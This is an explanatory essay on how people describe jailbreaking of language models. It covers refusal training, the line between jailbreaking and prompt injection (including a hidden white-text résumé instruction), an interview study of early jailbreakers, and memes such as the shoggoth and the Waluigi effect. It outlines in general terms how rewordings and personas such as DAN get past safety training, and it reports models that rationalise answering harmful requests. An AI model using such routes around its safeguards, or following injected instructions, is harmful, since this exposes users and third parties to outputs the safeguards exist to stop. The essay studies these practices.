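# How people talk about jailbreaking language models, and what that language does to public views of AI safety

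## What jailbreaking is and where its words come from

Jailbreaking a language model means getting it to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer written requests. Many jailbreaks consist only of a prompt, the text a user gives the model, worded so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. People began posting jailbreaks in large numbers when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The practice had no common name then, and people described it in borrowed words. They talked about walls and guards, spells, helping the model break out, and persuading it.

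Most people will probably never try a jailbreak. They learn about the practice from descriptions of it, so those descriptions could plausibly affect how safe they think AI is and whose job they think it is to make it safer. How much a description misleads them depends on what a safeguard actually is.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, describes development as a sequence of stages, starting with pre-training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections (the "weights") to reduce its mistakes. The resulting "base model" has learned from a great deal of human writing. Developers filter the data, but some dangerous and offensive material gets through. A base model does not consistently refuse requests.

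That habit comes from post-training, in which developers train the base model further on examples of good answers, then reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the ones they don't. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to decline some requests, which the field calls "refusal". Developers may also train the model on known kinds of attack, so that it learns to refuse a disguised request as well as a plain one.

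Then the developer builds a product around the model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Some of these additions affect safety. The developer usually gives the model written instructions before the user's text, and may add safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block some of them. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a news summary of the same review, explains the layers with an image of stacked Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and the developer hopes that no hole runs through the whole stack.

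A person who fails to get an answer may have run into a tendency inside the model, or into separate software that stopped the exchange. A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Safety training creates the tendency by making a refusal much more probable when a request resembles the ones in the training data, but it mostly leaves the model's earlier abilities intact. If the same harmful request arrives in unfamiliar wording, an answer may become more probable again. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this as a failure of invariance, meaning that the output changes with the surface form of the prompt even though the intent stays the same.

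Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what alignment training does inside GPT-2 medium, a small and now very old model. They first located internal components that push the output towards abusive words. They then trained the model on pairs of continuations, one abusive and one clean, to favour the clean one. On 1,199 provocative prompts, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the components for abusive language had barely changed. Tiny changes across the whole network had combined so that the same prompts now activated those components less. The paper describes the abilities as "not removed, but rather bypassed", and a simple intervention brought the abusive output back.

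That result comes from one training method on one small model, and avoiding abuse is not quite the same as refusing a request. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on three models that are small by current standards and open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter their files. The study measured how easily a simple test could tell preferred answers from rejected ones by reading the model's internal activity. Two methods made this easier and two left it about the same. The other two, including the one Lee and colleagues used, made it harder in two of the three models. How deep post-training goes therefore seems to depend on the method and the model.

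The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is a broader version of the "bypassed" idea. It holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training and that later training only selects a manner of answering. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey, cites several studies against it in which later training did add knowledge of a particular field. The hypothesis is too strong as a general claim, but explaining jailbreaks requires only the narrower idea that safety training can be bypassed while most of the model's abilities remain. The evidence for this from large models is fairly direct. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its performance on science tests, while the far more capable Opus 4.6 lost under 8%.

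Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, either by keeping it out of the training data or by training the finished model to "unlearn" it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering the data is hard to do without errors at scale, and unlearning is still fragile. The report also finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

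### From Unix jails to iPhones to chatbots

In computing, jails came before jailbreaks. A 1979 version of the Unix operating system had a command, chroot, that changed which folder a program treated as the top of the file system, hiding everything outside that folder from the program. People later used it to contain programs they did not trust, although Poul-Henning Kamp, a programmer quoted in Klara Systems' *FreeBSD Jails the Beginning of FreeBSD Containers*, says nobody had intended it as a security mechanism. Kamp later built a stronger version for FreeBSD, a descendant of Unix, and called it a jail. Kamp and Watson explain in *Jails* that even users with special privileges could act only within the jail's bounds. The customers were internet hosting companies, which needed to let people who did not trust one another share a machine. Jails protected these people from one another, and anyone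 who broke out put the others at risk.

The word "jailbreak" probably started with tools for getting out of these enclosures, though this is not certain. Its modern sense dates from the iPhone. Within days of the phone's release in the summer of 2007, developers had a tool that removed Apple's restrictions on it. Owners used such tools to change how the phone looked and to install programs that Apple had not approved, some of them pirated. Apple sometimes rejected programs for reasons other than security. It once rejected an app by a Pulitzer-winning cartoonist under a rule against ridiculing public figures. Over the years, Apple added many features that resembled ones jailbreakers had built first.

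Jailbreaking then spread to game consoles, and in 2011 Sony sued George Hotz, who was 21, and others for jailbreaking the PlayStation 3. By the time chatbots arrived, the word already had a sympathetic meaning for many technically minded people, that of an owner freeing a device from a maker who controls it too tightly.

Much of that meaning doesn't carry over to chatbots. People who jailbroke iPhones owned them, and they changed the software on the device to remove limits that Apple's programmers had written in code. A chatbot usually runs on the company's computers, and the user has only an account. Its limits are partly learned behaviour, and a prompt doesn't change the model, so the next customer gets the same one. The user gets an answer rather than control of a machine, and if that answer does harm, it may well be to someone else. Open-weight models are the exception, because someone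 who downloads one can alter it permanently, which is much closer to what iPhone owners did.

In *Summon a demon and bind it*, an interview study of early jailbreakers, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) point out that getting around a phone maker's controls took specialised knowledge, while someone with no training in computing can attack a chatbot in ordinary language. Seeing whether the attack worked also takes no training, since the result is in ordinary language.

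Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour. The distinction can matter politically. In June 2026, Anthropic described the jailbreak that had prompted a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026).

### Prompt injection, red teaming and guardrails

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who had popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that he kept seeing it used to mean jailbreaking. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two by their target. Jailbreaking tries to "subvert safety filters built into" large language models themselves. Prompt injection targets an application built on a model, and it works because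 the application combines the developer's trusted instructions with text from an untrusted source. The model receives both as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

A job applicant who hides a line of white text in a résumé telling the recruiter's AI to rate the application highly is attempting a prompt injection. The line may contain nothing dangerous or forbidden. The attack deceives the user, in this case the recruiter, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. One attack can combine the two, which is presumably part of why people confuse the terms. Willison's wording needs a small amendment for current products, because some of the filters that jailbreakers try to get past are classifiers outside the model.

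The term "red teaming" comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy so that the blue team can find weaknesses in its defences. Applied to language models, it means attacking a system in order to improve it. Inie and colleagues define it broadly enough to include amateurs who share their results with their peers and the public, but they treat the absence of malice as essential. The same prompt can be red teaming when a tester reports it to the developer and misuse when someone else wants the answer, so a reader can't tell which it was from the prompt alone.

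"Guardrails" is the everyday word for everything that limits a model's output, whether safety training, written instructions or classifiers. A road guardrail is a fixed steel barrier beside the traffic. It is the same for every car, and it is there for drivers who slip, not for drivers who want to go over the edge. The image fits a classifier fairly well, since a classifier is a separate part that a developer can add or remove. It fits safety training badly, because the same weights produce both the refusal and the harmful answer, and how firmly the model refuses depends on how the user words the request.

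Refusals can also weaken when nobody is attacking them. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models became more willing to answer harmful requests after further training on harmless mathematics, science or coding problems, in one case only about a thousand of them. The models' written reasoning tended to assume an innocent purpose, such as fiction or education, even though the models could still classify the requests as harmful. The title extends "jailbreak" to a case with no jailbreaker, and "guardrails" would fit even less well because nobody removed any.

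### Four ways of describing a jailbreak

Metaphors help people think about unfamiliar things, but Inie and colleagues point out that they can also influence reasoning without anyone noticing. Most talk about jailbreaking falls into four frames. Each frame implies who is acting and what kinds of things the model and its safeguards are. The first three phrases in the table come from people Inie and colleagues interviewed, and the fourth is ordinary English.

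| Frame | Everyday phrase | Who is acting | What the model is | What a safeguard is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress | "getting around the walls" | An attacker, against the company defending the place | A building with something guarded inside | A wall, a guard or a barrier |
| Summoning | "invoking GPT-3" | A conjurer who only half understands the spell | A spirit or demon that the right words call up | A binding on whatever appears |
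| Liberation | "get it to break out" | A rescuer, against a jailer | A prisoner, or a mind that someone has censored or damaged | A cell, a gag or an injury |
| Bargaining | "talk it into it" | Two parties dealing with each other | A counterpart with wants and weak spots | The counterpart's resolve |

The fortress frame is the least anthropomorphic, since it attributes no human thoughts or feelings to the model. It also makes a jailbreak sound like a hole that a competent builder could fill, which is truer of some classifier failures than of a learned tendency. The summoning frame allows for unpredictability and fits a model's ability to speak as many different characters, or personas, depending on the prompt, but it makes a statistical process sound occult.

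Liberation and bargaining talk both treat the model as a person, but they explain its refusals differently. In liberation talk, the company has imposed the refusal, and the "real" model would answer if it could. Bargaining talk treats the refusal as the model's own, which it gives up in response to flattery, payment or threats. Neither view follows from how models work, because training produces both the refusal and the helpful manner of the answer that replaces it.

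People who say "jailbreak" may have either of two frames in mind. Literally, a jailbreak is an escape, which makes the model a prisoner who wants to get out. But much of the security talk around the word describes a break-in, in which a user outside tries to reach the forbidden material inside.

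## Interviews with early jailbreakers

The best evidence on whether early jailbreakers pictured a break-in or an escape comes from *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study by Inie and colleagues published in the journal PLOS ONE in January 2025. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A few talked of themselves as sorcerers, as the title suggests. Talk of walls and guards was more common, and there was hardly any talk of prisoners escaping.

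### How the researchers worked

The study uses grounded theory, a method from sociology that suits subjects where nobody yet has a theory worth testing. The researcher starts with open questions rather than a hypothesis, collects accounts from people who do the activity being studied, labels passages in those accounts, and builds categories from the labels. Analysis begins with the first interview, so early answers can change later questions. The result is a description of what the activity is, why people do it, and how they do it.

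Grounded theory doesn't estimate how common anything is, so Inie and colleagues mostly avoid giving counts. They do give rough ranges for the words they use instead. "Most" means more than 14 of the 28 participants, "many" or "several" means 7 to 13, "some" means 4 to 6, and "few" means 2 or 3.

The researchers first approached the people most active in discussing and demonstrating jailbreaking online, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They stopped at 28 interviewees because new interviews were adding little to the categories. The interviewees' employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities. Their jobs ranged from distinguished engineer and penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) to artist, student and "inventory at a weed farm".

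The interviews were loosely structured video calls, and the researchers waited until the end to explain what they were looking for. After the first interview, they began asking people to share their screens and attack a model live, because concrete examples made the conversation more productive.

The interviews produced 1,603 minutes of recordings, a little under an hour per person. Software transcribed them, and the researchers labelled the transcripts by hand. Two researchers labelled three interviews together, then invited one of the three interviewees to join them as an analyst. The enlarged team divided up ten more interviews and labelled another two together to make their labels consistent. Inie labelled the last 13 alone. The team applied 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages and sorted the labels into 16 categories and a leftover group.

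The interviewee who joined the team was presumably Jonathan Stray, who is an author of the paper and is also thanked as a participant in its acknowledgements. The researchers disclose that they recruited an interviewee for their knowledge of the social side of the subject, but this meant that one of the people interpreting the interviews had also been interviewed.

### What people called it

When asked what they would call the activity, six participants said prompt engineering, the ordinary term for wording a prompt well. Four said red teaming and four said prompt injection. Three each said gaming and hacking, and two each said jailbreaking and "exploitation of models". People often gave more than one answer, and they used at least 18 other terms. Some were dry, such as "input testing" and "fairness evaluation". Others included scrying, alchemy and spellcasting, each from a different person.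 One participant answered with a picture they had made, *Promptmancer*, in which a skull-faced figure in a futuristic suit conjures shapes on a wall.

Only two of the 28 interviewees offered "jailbreaking" as the name for the activity, although screenshots of "jailbreaks" were already widespread on Twitter and Reddit. One participant said that it had become a game "to jailbreak, as they say", which suggests that the word still felt borrowed. The most popular term, "prompt engineering", doesn't imply an enemy or something to break. One participant said that prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, while red teaming means getting it to do something you want but its creators don't.

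Inie and colleagues chose the name "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model), which four participants had used. They justify it by five features they found in the interviews. The participants were looking for limits, meant no harm, wrote their prompts by hand, built on one another's work, and had what the researchers call an "alchemist mindset". The name is reasonable, but it also affects how readers see the participants, because it implies good intentions. Readers would probably think of the same 28 people a little differently if they were called "prompt hackers".

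### Eight images of the model

The researchers also tagged the metaphors that participants used for attacking a model, and grouped them by what each one implied the model was. The researchers chose the group headings, so someone who talked about getting past a guard did not necessarily think of the model as a fortress.

| The model as | A phrase from the interviews | People quoted |
|---|---|---|
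| Fortress | "bypassing the guard" | 7 |
| Object in space | "pushing it into a corner" | 5 |
| Vehicle | "steering the model" | 3 |
| Landscape | "get stuck in the local maxima" | 2 |
| Material | "let's try to bend it" | 2 |
| Deity | "ideas and patterns from some religious services" | 2 |
| Cake | "Morality has been baked into this thing" | 2 |
| Captive or servant | "I'll force it to correct whatever it has done" | 2 or 3 |

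The last column counts the different people quoted under each heading. These counts are only a rough guide because the researchers published examples rather than totals. They also withheld one speaker's number, hence the "2 or 3". However, they say that the fortress was the most frequent image, followed by the object in space.

Six of the eight images describe the model as a thing or a place. Only the deity and the captive or servant describe it as a being. The deity heading is based on a few remarks from two people, and bargaining has no heading. This should surprise anyone who has heard that jailbreakers mainly talk about summoning spirits and striking bargains.

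The fortress metaphor's lead in the count should be discounted, because "bypass" and "backdoor" are stock terms in computer security, and a security professional who uses them may not be picturing a building. The same applies to landscape metaphors, since "gradient descent" and "local maxima" are standard mathematical terms based on a comparison between an equation and hilly ground. Part of what the researchers counted is therefore the ordinary vocabulary of the participants' jobs. That vocabulary could still shape how people think about the problem, perhaps more easily because nobody notices it as a metaphor. The researchers also classified one phrase, "boundary crossing", as both fortress and landscape.

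The interviews offer even less support for the liberation frame than for the summoning frame. Of the three phrases under "captive or servant", two are about controlling the model, by forcing it to correct itself or by subjugating it. Only the third, about how difficult it is to get the model to break out, is about escape. These early jailbreakers seldom described themselves to the researchers as rescuers, even if they saw themselves that way.

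The second most common image, pushing an object into a corner, doesn't belong to any of the four frames because it involves no wall, spell, jailer or counterpart. It fits the mechanics of rewording a prompt fairly well, but it barely includes a safeguard, except perhaps as resistance to the push.

In the small category of cake metaphors, one participant began by describing an "ethics layer" that developers had put on top of the model, then stopped and said that they had "baked into it" instead. The first wording implies that the ethics could be removed without changing the rest of the model, while the second implies that they cannot be removed, like an ingredient in a finished cake. Safety training falls between the two, since it is spread through the network but can still be bypassed.

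Bargaining is harder to judge, because it may have come up in the interviews even though it isn't in the table. Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies in the same recordings, and one of them was persuasion and manipulation. One participant thought of prompts as directions for a diligent person with "maybe a high school education" who isn't allowed to ask questions. Another told a model that they were only trying to do the right thing, and believed that this had worked. Interviewed for *LLM red teamers* (Dolan, 2025), a news article about the study, Inie compared attacking a model to social engineering, the security term for tricking people into giving something away.

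The most likely explanation is that persuasion didn't register as a metaphor. Jailbreaking a chatbot involves no physical walls, so "getting around the walls" stands out as a figure of speech. But someone who types a plea into a chat window can literally describe it as pleading, so a count of metaphors would miss this even if it were very common. The interviews are therefore evidence against summoning as the main image among early jailbreakers, but they don't settle how important bargaining was. The bargaining they do record is mostly persuasion and trickery, and none of the 35 techniques on the researchers' list is an offer of payment.

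### The alchemist mindset

The researchers use "alchemist mindset" to mean a willingness to work without understanding. Participants often couldn't say why a prompt had succeeded, and a prompt that worked one day might fail the next because the developer had updated the model. Some gave up on explanation and mixed things together to see what happened. Most participants thought "engineering" implied more planning than they did. One said the activity was like hacking only "in the sense of hacking at something with a machete".

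Much of the magic talk in the paper comes from one interviewee, P19, who mentioned religious services and rejected the idea of a toolbox in favour of a "pile of powders and potions" with unknown contents. P19 also described prompting as summoning a thing and then willing it to act, which is evidently where the paper's title comes from. P19 added that no analogy would fit perfectly.

P19 defended this vocabulary, which grew out of a running joke in Twitter group chats that machine learning is closer to alchemy than to science. P19 liked it because it was fun, but also because it helped people stay honest and "not get too deep into believing your own hype". A person who calls a prompt a spell is admitting that they don't know why it works, rather than claiming the greater knowledge that "engineering" implies.

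Within the group, occult language seems to have worked as a form of modesty, almost the opposite of the usual worry that it makes a model seem more mysterious than it is. Outsiders may well hear it differently. Someone who reads that engineers call their models demons could easily take that as a factual description of the models. We can't tell from the interviews whether outsiders do this, because everyone interviewed was an insider.

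Dolan quotes Inie as saying that the more senior interviewees were, the more likely they were to describe their work in arcane terms. Inie found this puzzling, and the paper gives no figures for checking it. The article also shows how retelling can exaggerate the use of magical language. It reports that "many" participants described their work in terms like alchemy, magic or scrying, whereas the naming counts have one person for alchemy and one for scrying.

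One participant spoke of subjugating AI agents, then later in the interview told the researchers, "Maybe don't put my name on that data point." The researchers removed even the participant number. The participant had apparently realised that the remark would sound to others like a wish to dominate something. The researchers report no such request from anyone who talked about walls or guards. People may notice a metaphor more readily when it treats the model as a person than when it treats the model as a building, though one embarrassed participant is slim evidence for that.

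### Why they did it

Most participants attacked models in their own time, and most said they did it simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Curiosity was the other common reason. One participant would wonder idly whether a model would do something, then spend an hour or two on trial and error in a sort of trance. Another wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax. When that didn't work out, they asked for a story in which the two sat in the woods and discussed their feelings, and liked it better. Some participants experimented as part of making art.

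Many participants were also worried about harm, and a few of them jailbroke models to change what other people believed about AI safety. One did not want Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, or anybody else to think that the company had its models under control, and wanted people to see that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". Another wanted software developers to know about prompt injection, because without a fix there were applications that they shouldn't build.

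Inie and colleagues report that most participants worried more about security problems than about the incidents that had drawn the most media attention. Offensive output was the usual example of such incidents. Several participants doubted that it mattered much, particularly when the only person who saw it had spent twenty messages trying to provoke it. The harms they raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking, and attacks on any system that takes instructions in ordinary language. One participant complained of "squabbling" over whether to worry about murder bots or racist bots when nobody knew how to fix either.

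When the researchers asked about outside rewards, many participants mentioned standing among their peers. One had gone viral by getting ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. Some were professional red teamers or researchers, and one hobbyist said they wanted to be hired. Participants were careful about credit. One who had written a blog post full of jailbreaks stressed that most of the examples were other people's. The same participant was the only one to report criticism for posting, from a reader who thought that publicising jailbreaks was turning them into a craze.

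Participants disagreed about the effect on the public. One expected openly shared jailbreaks to make more people aware of how fragile the models were. Another feared that people would check the models less carefully as the models improved, because errors would be too rare for anyone to learn to recognize them.

### Who is missing from the interviews

Twenty-four of the 28 participants were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to talk. Earlier research had found that women are, on average, less interested than men in tinkering with technology, and the researchers suggest this may help explain why they came across so few women.

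A more serious gap is that the researchers looked for people who had posted jailbreaks in public. Someone who simply wanted a forbidden answer, let alone one to use in a crime, had little reason to post. The researchers concede that participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. Because their definition of red teaming excludes malice, the finding that red teamers mean no harm is also partly circular. The interviews do show that a sizeable group of people jailbroke models for fun, out of curiosity or from public spirit, and talked about it freely, but they can't show what share of all jailbreakers these people made up.

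The group was also very small. P19 guessed that "at most like a dozen people on Twitter" were active in it. Asking each interviewee to recommend others recruits through friendships, so a joke from one group chat could appear in several interviews and look like several independent uses. The same people also wrote about the subject. The acknowledgements include Simon Willison, who has compared prompting to casting spells in an essay, and other well-known writers on jailbreaks. Practitioners' essays and these interviews therefore come partly from the same people, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

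These conversations took place when ChatGPT was weeks old and most participants were still improvising their vocabulary. "Jailbreaking" has since become the standard word, so the count of two out of 28 reflects only that early period. Inie told Dolan that individual attacks go out of date quickly while the general theory "has held well", but that claim is about people's strategies and reasons, not their metaphors.

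### What later studies add

The best check on the motives is a survey of ordinary users. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and analysed the answers of 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. People may jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the term, so the survey asked whether a chatbot had ever refused them something and whether they had then tried to get it anyway. Of the 351 people who had been refused, 231 had tried, which is about two thirds of that group and 28% of all those who answered.

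This broad definition of jailbreaking includes anyone who rephrased a question and tried again, and the survey didn't record whether they succeeded. One respondent was writing a book and needed a gory scene. Another felt the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

The survey respondents' motives overlap with those of the 28 interviewees. Many respondents wanted to explore the chatbot's limits (129 people) or to be entertained (121), which correspond to the interviewees' curiosity and fun. But 120 respondents wanted specific information, which hardly features as a motive in the interviews. The survey doesn't show how many ordinary users share the interviewees' concern about harm or interest in reputation, because its set answers included neither.

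Women were under-represented here too, though less than in the interviews. They made up 26% of those who had tried to get past a refusal, compared with 42% of the whole sample. The interviews probably exaggerate a real gender difference.

Grosse and Ebert end up doubting the word "jailbreaking". Most of the people they counted would probably not call themselves jailbreakers, and "exploring a new technology" might describe most cases better. The 28 early enthusiasts mostly used other words, so they might have agreed.

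Later studies interviewed people who do this professionally. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with red teamers in companies and universities about their working methods and ideal workplace. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts for testing models. Some treated red teaming as open exploration, much as the hobbyists had, and others as a classification task. Their approach varied with their academic background.

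Neither study was designed to count metaphors, but in the second, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teaming inherited from the military and computer security the idea that harm comes from hostile outsiders. Testers who think this way look for attackers and are less likely to look for harms to people who aren't attacking anything, such as a model repeating racial stereotypes or treating a dialect as inferior. If they are right, the fortress frame affects which dangers testers look for.

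*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) describes a different motive among queer artists who used GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3. They worked around the moderation because it was blocking their art. The study describes the restrictions as paternalistic and as a way of keeping users in line. This is close to liberation talk, except that the user is the one who needs freeing, and the model doesn't have to have a suppressed true self.

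The idea of freeing the model comes up in journalists' interviews from 2026. To Vima's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), a Greek newspaper article based partly on Guardian interviews, describes David McCarthy of San Jose, California, who runs a group of almost 9,000 jailbreakers and calls jailbreaking a constant obsession. According to a summary on index.vn, McCarthy believes that safety filters make AI less truthful and wants models to have more freedom, but feels conflicted about techniques that could also help criminals. Podcast Insider's summary of a Guardian podcast quotes the remark that some people see the companies' decisions as "a kind of information jail" from which they must free the model.

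These accounts show that liberation talk exists in a community that has grown from P19's dozen to thousands, and that a study of the dozen could easily have missed it. They can't show that such talk has become more common, because they are second-hand and cover only a few people, whom a journalist chose, perhaps because they were good talkers.

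## Summoning and freeing: what practitioners write

Summoning and freeing hardly came up in the interviews, but both are easy to find in what practitioners publish. Essays and memes compete for attention, and demon imagery attracts more of it than a phrase like "steering the model", so published writing is poor evidence of how common a metaphor is. It is better evidence of what practitioners mean by the metaphor, because they often explain it. It is also the part of their talk that outsiders can read.

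### Prompts as spells

For a few weeks in the autumn of 2022, Simon Willison told other programmers that writing prompts was like casting spells. He explains his reasoning in *Is the AI spell-casting metaphor harmful or helpful?* (Willison, 2022). Programmers can look up what each command in ordinary code does, but prompts have no such manual. People try fragments of text, keep the ones that work, combine them and swap them with friends. Nobody, including the people who built the model, can say exactly why a fragment works. For example, adding "Trending on artstation", a reference to a website for artists, improved pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, but users had only a vague idea why.

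Willison also liked the image because it conveyed danger. Wizards in fiction often lose control of forces they only half understand, and he pictured prompt injection as good and evil wizards throwing spells and counter-spells at each other.

Programmers compared themselves to sorcerers long before chatbots. DeLong (2023), in *Are at Least Some of Us About to Replace "Programming" wiþ "Invocation"?*, quotes a textbook by Abelson and Sussman, first published in 1985, that compares programs to a sorcerer's spells because they conjure up processes. The textbook's spells work precisely, and the danger comes from novices who haven't thought through what their spells will do, whereas even an expert can't work out the result of Willison's spells beforehand.

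An argument on Twitter then persuaded Willison that the value of the metaphor depends on the audience. Another engineer hears "spell" as "you will have to experiment", but a member of the public may hear that these systems are magic, and so "permanently beyond their understanding and control". It also depends on which magic the listener has in mind. Willison grew up on Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels, where wizards are mostly academics and the best witchcraft is applied psychology, so he understands the metaphor differently from someone who thinks of fairies granting wishes. He decided to keep it for "fellow nerds" and look for better ones for everybody else.

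This repeats one interviewee's defence of magic talk, that it admits ignorance, and adds that the admission gets lost outside the group. Willison's claim about how the public hears the word is a plausible guess, offered without evidence. The essay's alternative explanation avoids magic but can also mislead. It describes GPT-3 as a "stochastic parrot" that can only predict the next word, which was a poor guide to what later models could do.

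The worry about magic continued after that debate ended. Making Science Public (2026), a blog on the language of science, reviews recent work that questions the link between AI and magic. The work it reviews includes a 2023 post by Leon Furze about the "mythologising" of AI, meaning confusing it with magic, religion and the sublime.

### The demon and the shoggoth

Elon Musk made the most famous summoning remark about AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, when he said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reports that he went on to describe a man with a pentagram and holy water who is wrongly sure he can control the demon. Musk was not talking about prompts, and he wanted international regulation.

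Musk uses "demon" for AI as a whole, and the summoners are the people who build it. In Willison's version, any user can be the summoner, and the demon is an output they didn't expect. Schlesinger's *Demon Oriented Methodology* uses the word for the models that programmers now work with every day, and describes them as useful and knowledgeable but indifferent to consequences. Readers outside the field are most likely to know Musk's meaning. TechRadar was still running his line as its quote of the day in July 2026 (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon*). Readers who know that line may well connect a rude chatbot with the end of the world when they read that jailbreakers "summon" things.

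Practitioners have their own monster for language models, the shoggoth. In *At the Mountains of Madness*, a horror story H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931, shoggoths are shapeless masses that grow eyes and limbs as they need them. An alien race made them as slaves, and the slaves destroyed their makers. At the end of December 2022, a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a crude drawing of two shoggoths. One stood for GPT-3 as a base model, and the other, the same monster holding up a small smiley-face mask, stood for GPT-3 after training on human ratings.

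In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci traced the shoggoth image through 1,271 posts and 630 pictures from 2014 to early 2024. They found that people first compared AI with shoggoths in 2015, because a Google image tool was producing slug-like animals covered in eyes. "Shoggoth" then referred to the pictures the tool produced, until Tetraspace's drawing applied it to the model itself.

According to Goujon and Ricci, the meme at first marked people as insiders, since only those who followed AI closely could understand it. In February 2023 another user drew a more elaborate version with labels. The body stood for pre-training, a human face growing out of it for the first round of training on good answers, and the smiley for the final round on human preferences. That version became a teaching aid. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, used it to explain training in a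 series of posts that drew nearly 700,000 views. The *New York Times* ran an article on the meme in the spring of 2023.

People disagree about what is behind the mask. Tetraspace was answering a post that called GPT-3 a mirror, so in that conversation the monster was humanity, or at least everything humanity had put on the internet. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* explains the meme as the idea that companies mask the "true powers" of their products to make them fit for sale, which is close to liberation talk. In an image Musk posted, the mask was a polite refusal written across a greenish creature's body.

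Scholars outside the field have objected to the monster for different reasons. In *The Octopus is Back*, the historian Burton (2024) traces the tentacles to the imagery of empire, in which an octopus stands for a stealthy power taking over territory. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi accept the monster but argue that it is not new. They count markets and bureaucracies among its older cousins, because those systems also process what huge numbers of people know and nobody fully understands them either.

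*The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* points out that Lovecraft's shoggoths are mimics, with no voice except the imitated accents of their masters. The meme leaves out this resemblance to language models. Lovecraft's story also gives no motive for the shoggoths' revolt, which the essay compares to a machine malfunctioning. Unlike the essay's reading, the more familiar version of the story gives the shoggoths a hidden self. Lambert tells that version in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a lecture on post-training, in which they developed minds of their own and rebelled.

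Lambert considers the shoggoth meme stronger than ever, and had shoggoth stickers at a party during a big machine-learning conference in December 2025. Lambert thinks the meme is now less about one training method and more about how little anyone understands the models.

### The Waluigi effect

In March 2023, Nardo offered a theory to go with the summoning image in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. Nardo (2023) claims that training a model to have a good property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The names come from Nintendo's games, where Luigi is a friendly plumber and Waluigi is his nasty counterpart. Nardo writes of "summoning" both.

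The argument starts from the fact that a base model learns to continue all kinds of text. In real text, rules tend to appear near violations of them. A forum that bans talk of pink elephants has probably had trouble with people discussing them. Stories also pair heroes with villains who reverse their traits, so a reader who has met the kind, dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* can more or less predict Cruella De Vil. Finally, specifying a polite, honest, well-informed assistant takes a lot of information, but once training has done that, a user needs to add very little to specify a character with the opposite traits.

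Nardo concludes that a jailbreak replaces the well-behaved character with a badly behaved one that was possible all along. Talk of bargaining implies instead that the jailbreak corrupts the well-behaved character. The *Waluigi Effect* entry on LessWrong, the forum where Nardo's post appeared, counts most chatbot jailbreaks as examples of the effect, including the early persona DAN.

Nardo then claims that the bad character wins in the end. The reasoning is that a villain can pretend to be polite but a hero never says villainous things, so a single villainous answer rules out the hero for good, while no polite answer rules out the villain. As evidence, Nardo cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and stayed that way.

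Commenters found a flaw in this argument. Suppose Luigi always outputs A, Waluigi outputs A or B with equal chance, and each is equally likely at the start. Every A is twice as likely to come from Luigi, so it doubles the odds in Luigi's favour. After ten As in a row, the chance that this is Waluigi has dropped to 1 in 1,025. The chance that a B has appeared rises towards 50% as the conversation gets longer but never exceeds it, because half the time there was no Waluigi to begin with. Other commenters replied that a model can take in only a limited amount of text. If that limit is ten outputs, its estimate can never fall below 1 in 1,025, and a B will eventually appear. Models can take in far more text now than in 2023, which weakens this reply. Nardo conceded that the switch was not inevitable.

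*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a later post on the same forum, narrows the claim further. If the desired property is simple, and both it and its opposite are already common in the training data, more training towards the property shouldn't make the opposite any easier to reach.

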